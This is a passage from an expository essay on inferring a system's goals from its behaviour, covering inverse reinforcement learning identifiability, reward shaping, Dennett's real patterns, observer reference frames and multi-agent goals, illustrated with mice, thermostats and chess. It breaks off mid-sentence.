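*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023) applies the test to a forager that finds food with a sensor. Here viability is the forager's expected lifetime, and making the sensor noisier scrambles the forager's information. According to the summary in *The Physics of Life* (2025), noise below a threshold doesn't affect survival, but beyond it survival falls steadily as the noise increases. So the forager, too, picks up more information than it needs.

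For the forager, the researchers measured the information with *transfer entropy*, which is how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) cautions that this kind of prediction is not generally interchangeable with causal effect, and favours interventions on the source. The caution applies to the number of bits but not to the loss of viability, which does reflect a causal effect because scrambling is itself an intervention.

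A bigger limitation is that the test assumes survival is the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend using viability by arguing that it is defined for any physical system, whereas a utility function usually suits only one situation, and that nearly every other goal requires the system to stay in existence. They also hope that viability may be derivable from a system's own dynamics.

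Negative entropy is a rough measure of survival. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert note, so a system could become a different kind of thing and still score well. Freezing a bacterium solid would even raise its score. Expected lifetime avoids this problem, but neither measure can represent a goal that works against survival. Over decades, a smoker's knowledge of where to buy cigarettes would have negative value, so the smoker would be classed with a bacterium that swims away from food.

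## Whether behaviour can single out one goal

An observer who doesn't assume that survival is the goal has to infer the goal from what the system does. Several goals usually fit the same behaviour, and watching for longer doesn't always narrow them down. How far the observer can narrow them down depends largely on which goals the observer considers, how competent the observer takes the system to be, and how varied the system's situations are.

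### A utility function for every behaviour

Every policy maximises some utility function over histories. One such function gives a history a utility of 1 if the policy allows every action in it at the point where it is taken, and 0 otherwise, so following the policy always earns the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation, possibly a trivial one, which is a similar result about beliefs and goals together.

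Saying that a system maximises some utility function over histories therefore rules out no behaviour and predicts nothing. Suppose an observer has watched a mouse make ten choices between left and right. The next ten choices could go in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each of these maximises some utility function that also fits the first ten choices. To pick the right function, the observer would already have to know what the mouse will do.

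The claim that a system maximises utility rules out more behaviour if utility may depend only on the present state. Suppose a mouse could stay in either of two rooms but keeps moving back and forth. Leaving the first room is better than staying only if the second is worth more, and going back is better only if the first is worth more. Both can't be true, so the mouse's behaviour is optimal only if the rooms are worth the same, and then any other behaviour would be optimal too. But a guard who patrols two rooms moves in the same way and clearly has a goal, which is to leave neither room unchecked for long. A utility function that depends only on the present room can't represent that goal.

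### Inferring a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function from behaviour, usually in a known environment. The engineer Rudolf Kalman raised a version of it for control systems in 1964 (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its standard form in machine learning in 2000. A reward function is useful because it can predict what a system will do in a new environment, which a record of past actions cannot do by itself.

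Ng and Russell already knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they chose one by looking for the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one.

Some of the ambiguity is simple. A constant reward makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the best policy unchanged when the task has no end. A third kind of ambiguity, *potential shaping*, can change the apparent goal. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

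R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a mouse can stay where it is or move between a nest and a larder. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the larder, and γ is 0.5. Let Φ be 0 for the nest and 2 for the larder.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from nest to larder | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
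| Stay in the larder | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Go from larder to nest | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

With the original reward, the mouse likes being in the larder. With the new one, it likes arriving and dislikes leaving, but gets nothing from being there. Under both, the best policy is to go to the larder and stay. The added terms cancel along any path, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. A mouse that starts in the larder therefore loses 2 whatever it does, so the loss can't affect its choices.

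Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Any other change to the reward, except positive rescaling, may alter the best policies in some environment. Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper give an example in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Potential-based shaping would have taken back the reward each time the cyclist moved away from the goal.

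### What mistakes reveal

A mouse that always acts optimally shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. If the mouse always goes to the larder, an observer can't tell whether it would otherwise miss a crumb or a feast. A mouse that makes occasional mistakes reveals more, provided that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two standard models of noisy choice. If the observer knows the noise level, complete knowledge of the policy in one environment determines the reward except for two kinds of change, potential shaping and *redistribution*. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

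Cao and colleagues give a formula for the rewards that remain, using the same model of noisy choice as MacDermott and colleagues. If r(s,a) is the average reward for action a in state s, then

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here λ is the noise level, T gives the probability of each next state, and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, nk rewards are unknown, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free. The nest and larder have four unknown rewards and two observed frequencies, so two numbers are free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined for events with probability zero.

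### The system that always picks A

These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns its goal into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They divide a system into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

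Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between A and B, and always picks A. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser that likes A | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| A minimiser that dislikes A | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| A habit with no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards are |

The habit also fits any other reward function, since its planner ignores the rewards. Observing the system in more environments may not help. If it picks B whenever A is painted red, all three explanations can be adjusted to fit by adding an exception for red to the maximiser's liking for A, the minimiser's dislike of A, and the habit of picking A.

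Preferring the simplest account doesn't single out one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running a compatible planner on its reward reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. If that program has 1,000 bits, the habit takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. The maximiser takes the same bits, used to define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Both are therefore about as short as possible. Turning any maximiser into the corresponding minimiser takes only two minus signs, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

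They also argue that the account people would consider reasonable is longer than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The policy alone doesn't contain this information.

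This last step is a conjecture, and it may not apply to simpler systems. Shannon's chess program contains a scoring formula and a search, which together are far shorter than a list of its moves. A preference for simplicity would favour that account over the list, but not over the same program with the signs of both the formula and the search reversed.

It's reasonable to treat the choice between the descriptions "maximises R" and "minimises −R" as a convention when a system always picks A, but the difference matters more when a system makes mistakes. Somebody who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

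They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. People often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### One more condition

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem, which they call granularity. They ask how an observer can distinguish a goal with n conditions, all of which must hold, from a goal with the same n conditions and one more. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want cheese, or only cheese it can eat immediately. If the mouse has been able to eat every piece of cheese immediately so far, its behaviour fits both goals.

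An experimenter can test whether a goal depends on each condition in a known list. Suppose the cheese has always had the same ten features, such as being yellow, having a strong smell and lying on a plate, and the mouse comes only when all the features it requires are present. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of required features, but removing one feature at a time identifies the right combination in ten tests. These tests can't show whether the mouse also requires something nobody thought to list, such as the lighting in the laboratory.

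Comparing goals by how well they predict behaviour may even favour the goal with the extra condition. In CliffWorld, the search for the best utility function selected a smaller goal region than the one the experimenters had written. MacDermott and colleagues add that the score can depend on whether the observer records a target variable as yes/no or in finer grades.

### Restricting the possible goals

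The observer can rule out some kinds of goal in advance. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative to leaving out the system's own actions. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) consider rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, such as warmth and food. The weights are easier to determine when there are fewer features, but the true goal may depend on a feature the observer left out.

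The mouse on the icy floor shows what a restriction can achieve. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75. Suppose it gets 1 for ending up on the right and 0 for ending up on the left, so that choosing right is worth 0.75 on average. Now consider a rival reward that differs only when the mouse chooses right, giving −1 if it lands on the right and 6 if it slips to the left. The average is still

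0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 6 = 0.75,

so the two rewards produce the same behaviour on ice. If the ice melts and the mouse always lands where it chose, the original reward sends it right, for 1 instead of 0. The rival reward sends it left, for 0 instead of −1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the effects of actions change. A reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly may then imply anything about the new situation. This result depends on letting the reward vary with both the action and its outcome. If the observer allows only rewards that depend on where the mouse ends up, the rival is ruled out, and the right-hand side must be worth exactly 1 more than the left.

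### Assuming a level of rationality

Assuming a particular planner rules out explanations of a system that always picks A if they depend on a different planner. If the system is a maximiser, its reward for A is at least as high as its reward for B. If its choices are noisy and the observer knows the noise level, the observer can use the frequency of each choice to infer how much the rewards differ. Without knowing the noise level, the observer can't determine the scale of the reward.

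A wrong assumption about how people choose their actions leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. For example, an observer who assumes that everyone plays chess nearly optimally will conclude that poor players want to lose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways researchers have tried to avoid such errors. Some build known features of human behaviour into the planner, the model of how goals lead to actions, and others try to learn the planner from data. One study of the second approach reported significant practical difficulties.

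An observer can narrow down a system's goal from suboptimal behaviour if they know roughly how far it falls short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives conditions under which a finite number of imperfect demonstrators is enough to rule out every reward under which the truly optimal behaviour would be suboptimal by a chosen amount. Every reward for which that behaviour is optimal remains possible. The demonstrators' shortcomings must also fall within suitable limits, which aren't given for a bacterium or a mouse.

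### Watching in several environments

Suppose a second mouse in the nest and larder has the same reward as the first but is more patient, with γ = 0.9, and that each additional unit of value multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e, or about 2.7. If the mice like being in the larder, going there now is worth 1 more than waiting a step, whatever γ is, so each mouse goes with probability 0.73. If they like arriving and dislike leaving, the advantage of going now is 2(1 − γ). The first mouse still goes with probability 0.73, but the second goes with probability only 0.55. We can therefore use the second mouse's behaviour to tell which reward is right, even though the first mouse's behaviour fits both.

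Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Two noisy choosers with the same reward determine it up to an added constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. The exact condition is that the equations

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second system. If the condition fails, shaping can turn one reward into another in both environments at once, and behaviour in the two won't distinguish them.

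Rolland and colleagues turn this into an easier test. When only the discount factor differs, the observer subtracts the table of transition probabilities for each other action from the table for the first action, and stacks the results. With n states, the stacked table must have n − 1 independent rows. For staying and moving between the nest and the larder, the rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Only one is independent, but two states require only one, so two discount factors are enough.

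They also prove that sometimes no number of environments is enough to single out one reward. Suppose the mouse gets extra reward on sunny days and can't affect the weather. The extra reward never changes the mouse's choices, so an observer can't infer it from them. Missing it does no harm while the weather stays beyond the mouse's control, but the extra reward could matter if the mouse gained a way to reach a sunnier place. But an observer may not need to know the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two known environments also yields the best policy in a third.

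Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing a system's behaviour in suitably chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant, even when the system's choices are not noisy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the requirements for such experiments: the observer must be able to see everything relevant and design the environments, and the system must be optimal and generalise perfectly to each new one. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

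We can learn more about a system's goal if it can compare fragments of histories than if it only acts. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons determine the reward for every possible step if the noise in them is of a known kind. In the larder example, one could offer the mouse a choice between a single step into the larder and nothing at all, though it would be hard to get a mouse to understand the offer. A mouse that did understand would choose the step with probability 0.73 if the step is worth 1, and 0.88 if it is worth 2.

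### When the system has the wrong picture of the world

Changing a system's environment can expose a habit, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. But it may also reveal a false belief, which an observer could mistake for an unexpected goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even knowing the goal may not be enough to predict what a system will do.

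In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome Y, which also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of outcome and blood pressure. A second drug then fixes the patient's blood pressure at one level. Two models of the causes fit everything the system has learned. The treatments now give average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, so the system should choose the second treatment, but 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so it should choose the first.

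An observer who sees the system switch treatments might therefore infer the wrong goal. The remedy is to let the system learn how the new environment works before testing it. For cases where that isn't possible, Bellot and colleagues give bounds that sometimes rule out some choices, but in this example the bounds rule out neither treatment.

### How the six proposals fare

If a system's goal is defined as the one that best predicts its behaviour, several goals can still predict that behaviour equally well. Both main versions of this definition reduce the problem by restricting the possible goals and assuming a model of the system's mistakes.

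Interpreting states as beliefs and goals inherits even more ambiguity, because the imagined environment can vary along with the goal.

The causal proposal separates a habit from a goal, but not by itself a maximiser from a minimiser.

Under the attractor proposal, the observer doesn't have to infer a hidden preference, but still has to choose how large a set of states to name as the goal. Under the organisational proposal, the observer identifies the goal of self-maintenance from how a system's parts produce one another, so two systems that behave alike could differ in whether they have it. The proposal also covers further goals, such as wanting ginger ale, and for these the same behaviour again fits more than one goal. The probabilistic proposal defines goals in a way that avoids this ambiguity, except in systems that plan, where the observer has to infer preferences and beliefs together.

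### Cheese or an end to hunger

To decide between two goals, an experimenter needs a situation where the goals would lead to different actions and the system understands the consequences. Suppose an experimenter is testing whether a mouse wants cheese or wants to stop being hungry. For two weeks, the mouse eats both cheese and a blander but more filling porridge, so that it can learn how filling each one is. The experimenter then puts cheese at one end of a corridor and porridge at the other, and tests the mouse both hungry and well fed, swapping the foods' positions at random.

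| Account | When hungry | When well fed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Wants an end to hunger | Porridge | No preference |
| Always turns left | Whichever is on the left | Whichever is on the left |

If a mouse chose porridge when hungry and cheese when well fed, its behaviour would count against all three accounts, and it might have a goal that combines taste and hunger. If it chose cheese every time, the experimenter could reject hunger and habit, but not the possibility that it wants cheese only under laboratory lighting. Ruling that out would take another test with different lights. A mouse that dislikes cheese and always picks what it dislikes would also choose cheese every time. To rule out this possibility, the experimenter has to assume that mice generally choose what they like.

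## Whether the goal belongs to the system or to the description

Even if the feeding experiment rules out every account except that the mouse wants cheese, wanting cheese could be either a property of the mouse, like its weight, or part of a useful description that an observer has chosen.

### What a score for goals measures

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be used to identify an objective property of the system. They start from Dennett's view that predictive success justifies us in ascribing goals. If two ascriptions predict equally well, each in its own context, both are justified. A researcher who accepts this but treats the score as a measurement of the system's real goal is again assuming a hidden inner goal, which Dennett's approach doesn't require.

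Rajcic and Søgaard think that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow, in which case its surroundings are part of what makes cheese the goal. They accept that measuring goals may be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind the scores. McGregor and colleagues, who also regard the intentional stance as a choice, leave open whether some systems meet further conditions that make them true agents.

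The argument proves less than it seems to, because the score depends on both the observer's model and the mouse. Once an observer has chosen the utility, the variables and the baseline, anyone who calculates maximum entropy goal-directedness for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time will get 0.19 nats. With the same choices, a mouse with different habits would get a different score.

### Four choices that an observer makes

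Abel and colleagues make a broader case using a definition of agency adapted from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each of these criteria, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

The boundary between agent and environment can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a learning program walks along a cliff and a random number generator sometimes picks its next step. If the generator is part of the agent, the best policy is to stop taking random steps. If it is part of the environment, the agent can't stop the random steps, so the best policy is to keep further from the edge.

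The second criterion is meant to distinguish a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, since the ball supplies the wall's motion. Whether a causal model represents this difference depends on which variables the modeller includes, and Kenton and colleagues say that their method finds agents only relative to that choice.

An observer can attribute the goal of setting the room to 20 °C even to a broken thermostat whose output is always "20 °C". Dismissing this goal as meaningless requires a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, that the behaviour doesn't supply. Similarly, whether a working thermostat is adaptive depends on whether changes in output count as adaptation or only changes in its rule do, since its output changes with the temperature but its rule stays fixed. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect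 to something.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that somebody has to make them. Choosing a boundary largely means saying which thing one is talking about. A man holding a stick has a longer reach than the man alone, but that doesn't make reach depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may differ in kind from the other choices, but they think their case stands without it. They also leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis. The choice isn't arbitrary if some frames predict better than others.

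### A thermostat with and without its owner

Suppose the owner of a thermostat is most comfortable at 21 °C but has to pay for heating. Let discomfort grow with the square of the distance from 21 °C, and let each extra degree cost p. The owner then sets the dial to the temperature T that minimises

(21 − T)² + p × T,

which is T = 21 − p/2. At a price of 2 the owner chooses 20 °C, and at a price of 4 the owner chooses 19 °C.

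Where we draw a system's boundary affects how we describe the same events. If we draw it around a thermostat alone, the goal is the temperature set on the dial, say 20 °C. If we include the owner, the goal is a balance between comfort and cost, and 20 °C is only a means to it.

| Event | Thermostat alone | Thermostat and owner |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens a window | A disturbance, which the heater corrects | A disturbance, which the heater corrects |
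| A guest turns the dial to 25 °C | A new goal | A disturbance, which the owner corrects |
| The price rises from 2 to 4 | A new goal of 19 °C | The same goal, now best served by 19 °C |
| The sensor starts to read five degrees too low | The room settles at 25 °C | The owner turns the dial down to 15 °C, and the room returns to 20 °C |

The last row helps with the faulty thermostat, for which the attractor account gave the wrong goal. If we apply that account to the thermostat and its owner together, it gives 20 °C, the temperature the owner wants.

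The two descriptions are compatible. The formula T = 21 − p/2 converts the wider goal into the narrower one, and the descriptions differ only in which events they count as changes of goal. Not every boundary is as useful as these two. If we drew one around the thermostat and the neighbour's cat, including the cat wouldn't help us predict anything more about the room.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position between the view that beliefs and desires are things in the head and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars, but some of the dots are the wrong colour.

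Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can also send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. The list takes about 70 bits if 9 dots are wrong, 420 bits if 90 are wrong and 725 bits if 225 are wrong. If half the dots are wrong, the list alone takes nearly 900 bits, so the rule and list together are no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

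Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one and makes few. Suppose they bet one pound at a time at even odds. If Brown is right 95% of the time and has time for 100 bets, he wins £90 on average. If Jones is right only 75% of the time but can make 200 bets, he wins £100 on average. Which pattern to use depends on how much is lost through errors and how much effort the pattern takes, but neither man could make money from a pattern that wasn't there. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose believers also see elaborate patterns but have never got rich by betting on them.

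He also answers the suggestion that goals exist only for observers who aren't clever enough to do without them. The Game of Life has one simple rule and nothing hidden, so anyone with enough patience can predict every square. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer in it out of gliders and other patterns. An observer who recognised the computer could quickly work out its likely next move without calculating trillions of squares over many thousands of steps. Someone who calculated every square would make no mistakes but would miss a regularity that is really there.

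Dennett's realism has a limit. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can disagree more substantially. Two interpretations of a woman called Ella might both predict her behavior well over the years but disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster tonight. Each will sometimes be right where the other is wrong, and there may be no pattern in these successes that would let either interpreter improve. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact determines which beliefs and desires are really hers.

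Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. One could interpret a rock as playing chess, but only with a translation table that already contained the game.

### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

On the organisational view, the first of Abel and colleagues' four choices, where the system's boundary lies, is sometimes determined by the system itself. A cell makes its own membrane, which separates inside from outside whether or not a biologist describes it that way.

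For example, in one small network a turns into b, and b and c turn into each other. An observer could draw a boundary around any of seven sets of these species. Five of them, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a,b} and {a,c}, have reactions that produce something outside the set. The set {a,b,c} is closed but loses its a. Only {b,c} is an organisation, and every observer who applies the definition will find the same one.

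The observer still has to choose the list of reactions. If b and c slowly drain away, {b,c} passes the test over times too short for the loss to matter, but none of the seven sets passes over longer times. More than one boundary can also pass, as with a smoker's body and a smoking habit that each maintain themselves. The organisational view therefore greatly narrows the choice of boundaries, but not always to one. It doesn't help with the thermostat, which doesn't produce its own boundary.

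### Two mice and ten crumbs

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem with systems that respond to each other. They put two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other mouse. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on how the other chooses, so the graph of these dependencies contains a loop. Maximum entropy goal-directedness assumes a single agent in an environment that makes no decisions, so it doesn't cover this case.

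Game theorists deal with such loops by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are 6 crumbs on the left and 4 on the right, and mice that choose the same side share the crumbs equally. The table gives the number of crumbs for the first mouse, then for the second.

| | Second goes left | Second goes right |
|---|---|---|
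| First goes left | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First goes right | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Any outcome in which the mice choose different sides is an equilibrium. If the first mouse goes right, to the smaller pile, an observer who ignored the second mouse would conclude that the first prefers small piles. The first mouse actually wants as many crumbs as it can get, but the second is already taking the larger pile. Explaining the outcome therefore requires both mice's goals.

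An observer could also treat the pair as one system. Together the mice eat all 10 crumbs, so the pair seems to aim for the largest total, a goal that neither mouse has. An experimenter can test this by raising the left pile to 10 crumbs. A mouse now gets 5 by sharing the left pile and only 4 by having the right pile to itself, so both go left and leave 4 crumbs uneaten. A pair aiming for the largest total would still split up. The individual goals predict both outcomes, but the pair's supposed goal predicts only the first.

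Knowing the goals may not be enough to predict the outcome. With the original piles there is a third equilibrium, in which each mouse goes left with probability 0.8. The pair then eats 7.2 crumbs on average, fewer than the 7.5 it would get if each mouse tossed a coin. So with the same two goals, the pair can look highly coordinated or worse than random.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts changes its policy in response to anything. They assume that the higher-level description preserves every difference in the information the parts receive, and that every intervention on the group corresponds to one on its parts. Under these assumptions, describing a heap of stones as a single thing doesn't make it an agent.

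Calculating equilibria soon takes a lot of computation. Suppose each mouse makes ten moves, left or right, and can respond to the other's earlier moves. A complete plan has to cover 1,023 situations, so each mouse has about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed a method that divides such problems into smaller games and solves them one after another, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

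Another method, the *interactive POMDP*, describes the situation from the point of view of one mouse, which has a list of possible models of the other. Those models may contain models of the first mouse, which contain models of the second, and so on. People don't seem to reason beyond two or three such levels. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable once agents influence each other, and recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents.

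That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make goals depend on the observer, because a calculation can have a definite answer even if it is too long for anyone to finish. With two piles of crumbs, the calculation is easy, and one experiment is enough to favour the individual goals over the collective one.

### Agents made of smaller agents

The parts of an agent may also be agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes and treats an outcome's log probability as the agent's utility for it. The paper uses the logarithm because language models learn by raising the log probability of their training text.

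Several agents combine into one by *logarithmic pooling*. For two agents with equal weights, the combined probability of an outcome o is

P(o) = √(P₁(o) × P₂(o)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution, that is, if

Σ P(o) ln P₁(o) − Σ P₁(o) ln P₁(o) > 0.

Suppose a mouse has two drives that both favour cheese but differ over water and exploring. The numbers below follow a construction from a proof by Lee and colleagues. The last column instead uses *linear pooling*, which takes the ordinary average.

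| Outcome | First drive | Second drive | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Water | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Exploring | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

On its own, each drive has an expected utility of −0.33 nats. Logarithmic pooling raises both to −0.20 by making their shared highest-utility outcome more likely. Linear pooling lowers both to −0.56 because each drive's lowest-utility outcome now happens about one time in twenty.

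Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every agent gains from logarithmic pooling. With two outcomes, two agents that differ can't both gain, because the pooled probability lies between theirs. For example, if they give cheese probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, so the first agent gains 0.08 nats and the second loses 0.25. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

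Linear pooling cannot benefit one agent without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Averaging distributions never reduces uncertainty, so the weighted average of the agents' gains is never above zero. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen member decide for everyone. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries were hardest to model as single agents under that rule.

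The definition of benefit is questionable. If the first drive simply chose cheese every time, its expected utility would be −0.11, which is better than it gets from the pool. The gain from joining therefore comes from becoming more decisive, which the drive could do alone. If the drives instead aimed to match their preferred probabilities, as the tea drinker does, any departure from those probabilities would count as a loss, and neither would benefit from joining.

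Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be divided into any number of different sub-agents, which bears directly on whether the parts belong to the system. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) could consist of an eager drive with odds of 16 to 1 and an indifferent one with odds of 1 to 1. It could also consist of one drive with odds of 64 to 1 and another with odds of 4 to 1 against going. Both pairs combine to give exactly the same behaviour.

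The behaviour of the whole therefore doesn't reveal its parts. Lee and colleagues accept this limit and say that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network. They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses, much as a person might benefit from a demanding job that frustrates their desire for sleep.

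### Relative to a frame without being arbitrary

Descriptions of goals can depend on a frame in several ways, and only some of them leave the choice to the observer. The thermostat's goal changes when we include its owner, but a formula converts one goal into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two mice have different goals as individuals and as a pair, and these lead to different predictions, so an experimenter can test which description works better. Ella's two interpreters also make different predictions, but neither does better overall, so hers is the only one of the three cases where the evidence leaves the choice to the observer's convenience.

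In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) suggests that a description is objective if it stays the same when one observer replaces another. His example is nickel particles floating on water in an alternating magnetic field. They form snake-like chains that swim about, pick up loose particles and move faster as they grow. Observers find it hard not to see the chains as hungry predators, although physicists can explain the movement with the laws of magnetism and fluids.

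Beim Graben holds that the snakes only behave as if they had beliefs and desires, and that a system that really has them must also be able to ascribe them to itself and to the observers who ascribe them to it. This requirement excludes the snakes, but it also excludes bacteria and probably mice, so it seems to be a test for mutual understanding more than for having a goal.

The snakes also show why agreement between observers isn't always good evidence. A thousand people might agree that the snakes are hunting because people readily see animals in anything that moves in a certain way. Agreement between methods can be equally weak evidence. The resting place of a bead on a spring counts as its goal under both the attractor account and the probabilistic account, but both are based on the assumption that a system's usual states are the ones it aims for.

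Agreement between frames is stronger evidence that a goal belongs to the system when the frames rest on different assumptions and could easily have disagreed. Suppose the goal of getting cheese predicts a mouse's path well, the mouse switches sides after the cheese is moved to the other side, and it eats less when an experimenter scrambles what it knows about the cheese's location. Another frame might still give a different answer, but if the goal came only from the observer's choices, it would be hard to explain why such different tests agreed.

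## Whether the possible goals can be listed in advance

Before testing what a mouse wants, an observer has to decide which goals to consider. Orseau and colleagues' list included four balloons but left out avoiding walls. The other formalisms also start from lists. MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables, the attractor account assumes a set of states, and even Veloz's account of how goals come into being starts with all the possible reactions. An observer can add to a list that proves too short, but some theorists think no list drawn up in advance could be complete, because living things keep creating new variables and goals.

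### A screwdriver and a swim bladder

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. In 1265 nobody could have used one to short-circuit an electrical connection. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known. Organisms also find new uses for their own parts. Biologists believe that the swim bladder, which helps a fish stay at a given depth, evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into them. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped them fly.

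Applied to goals, the argument runs as follows.

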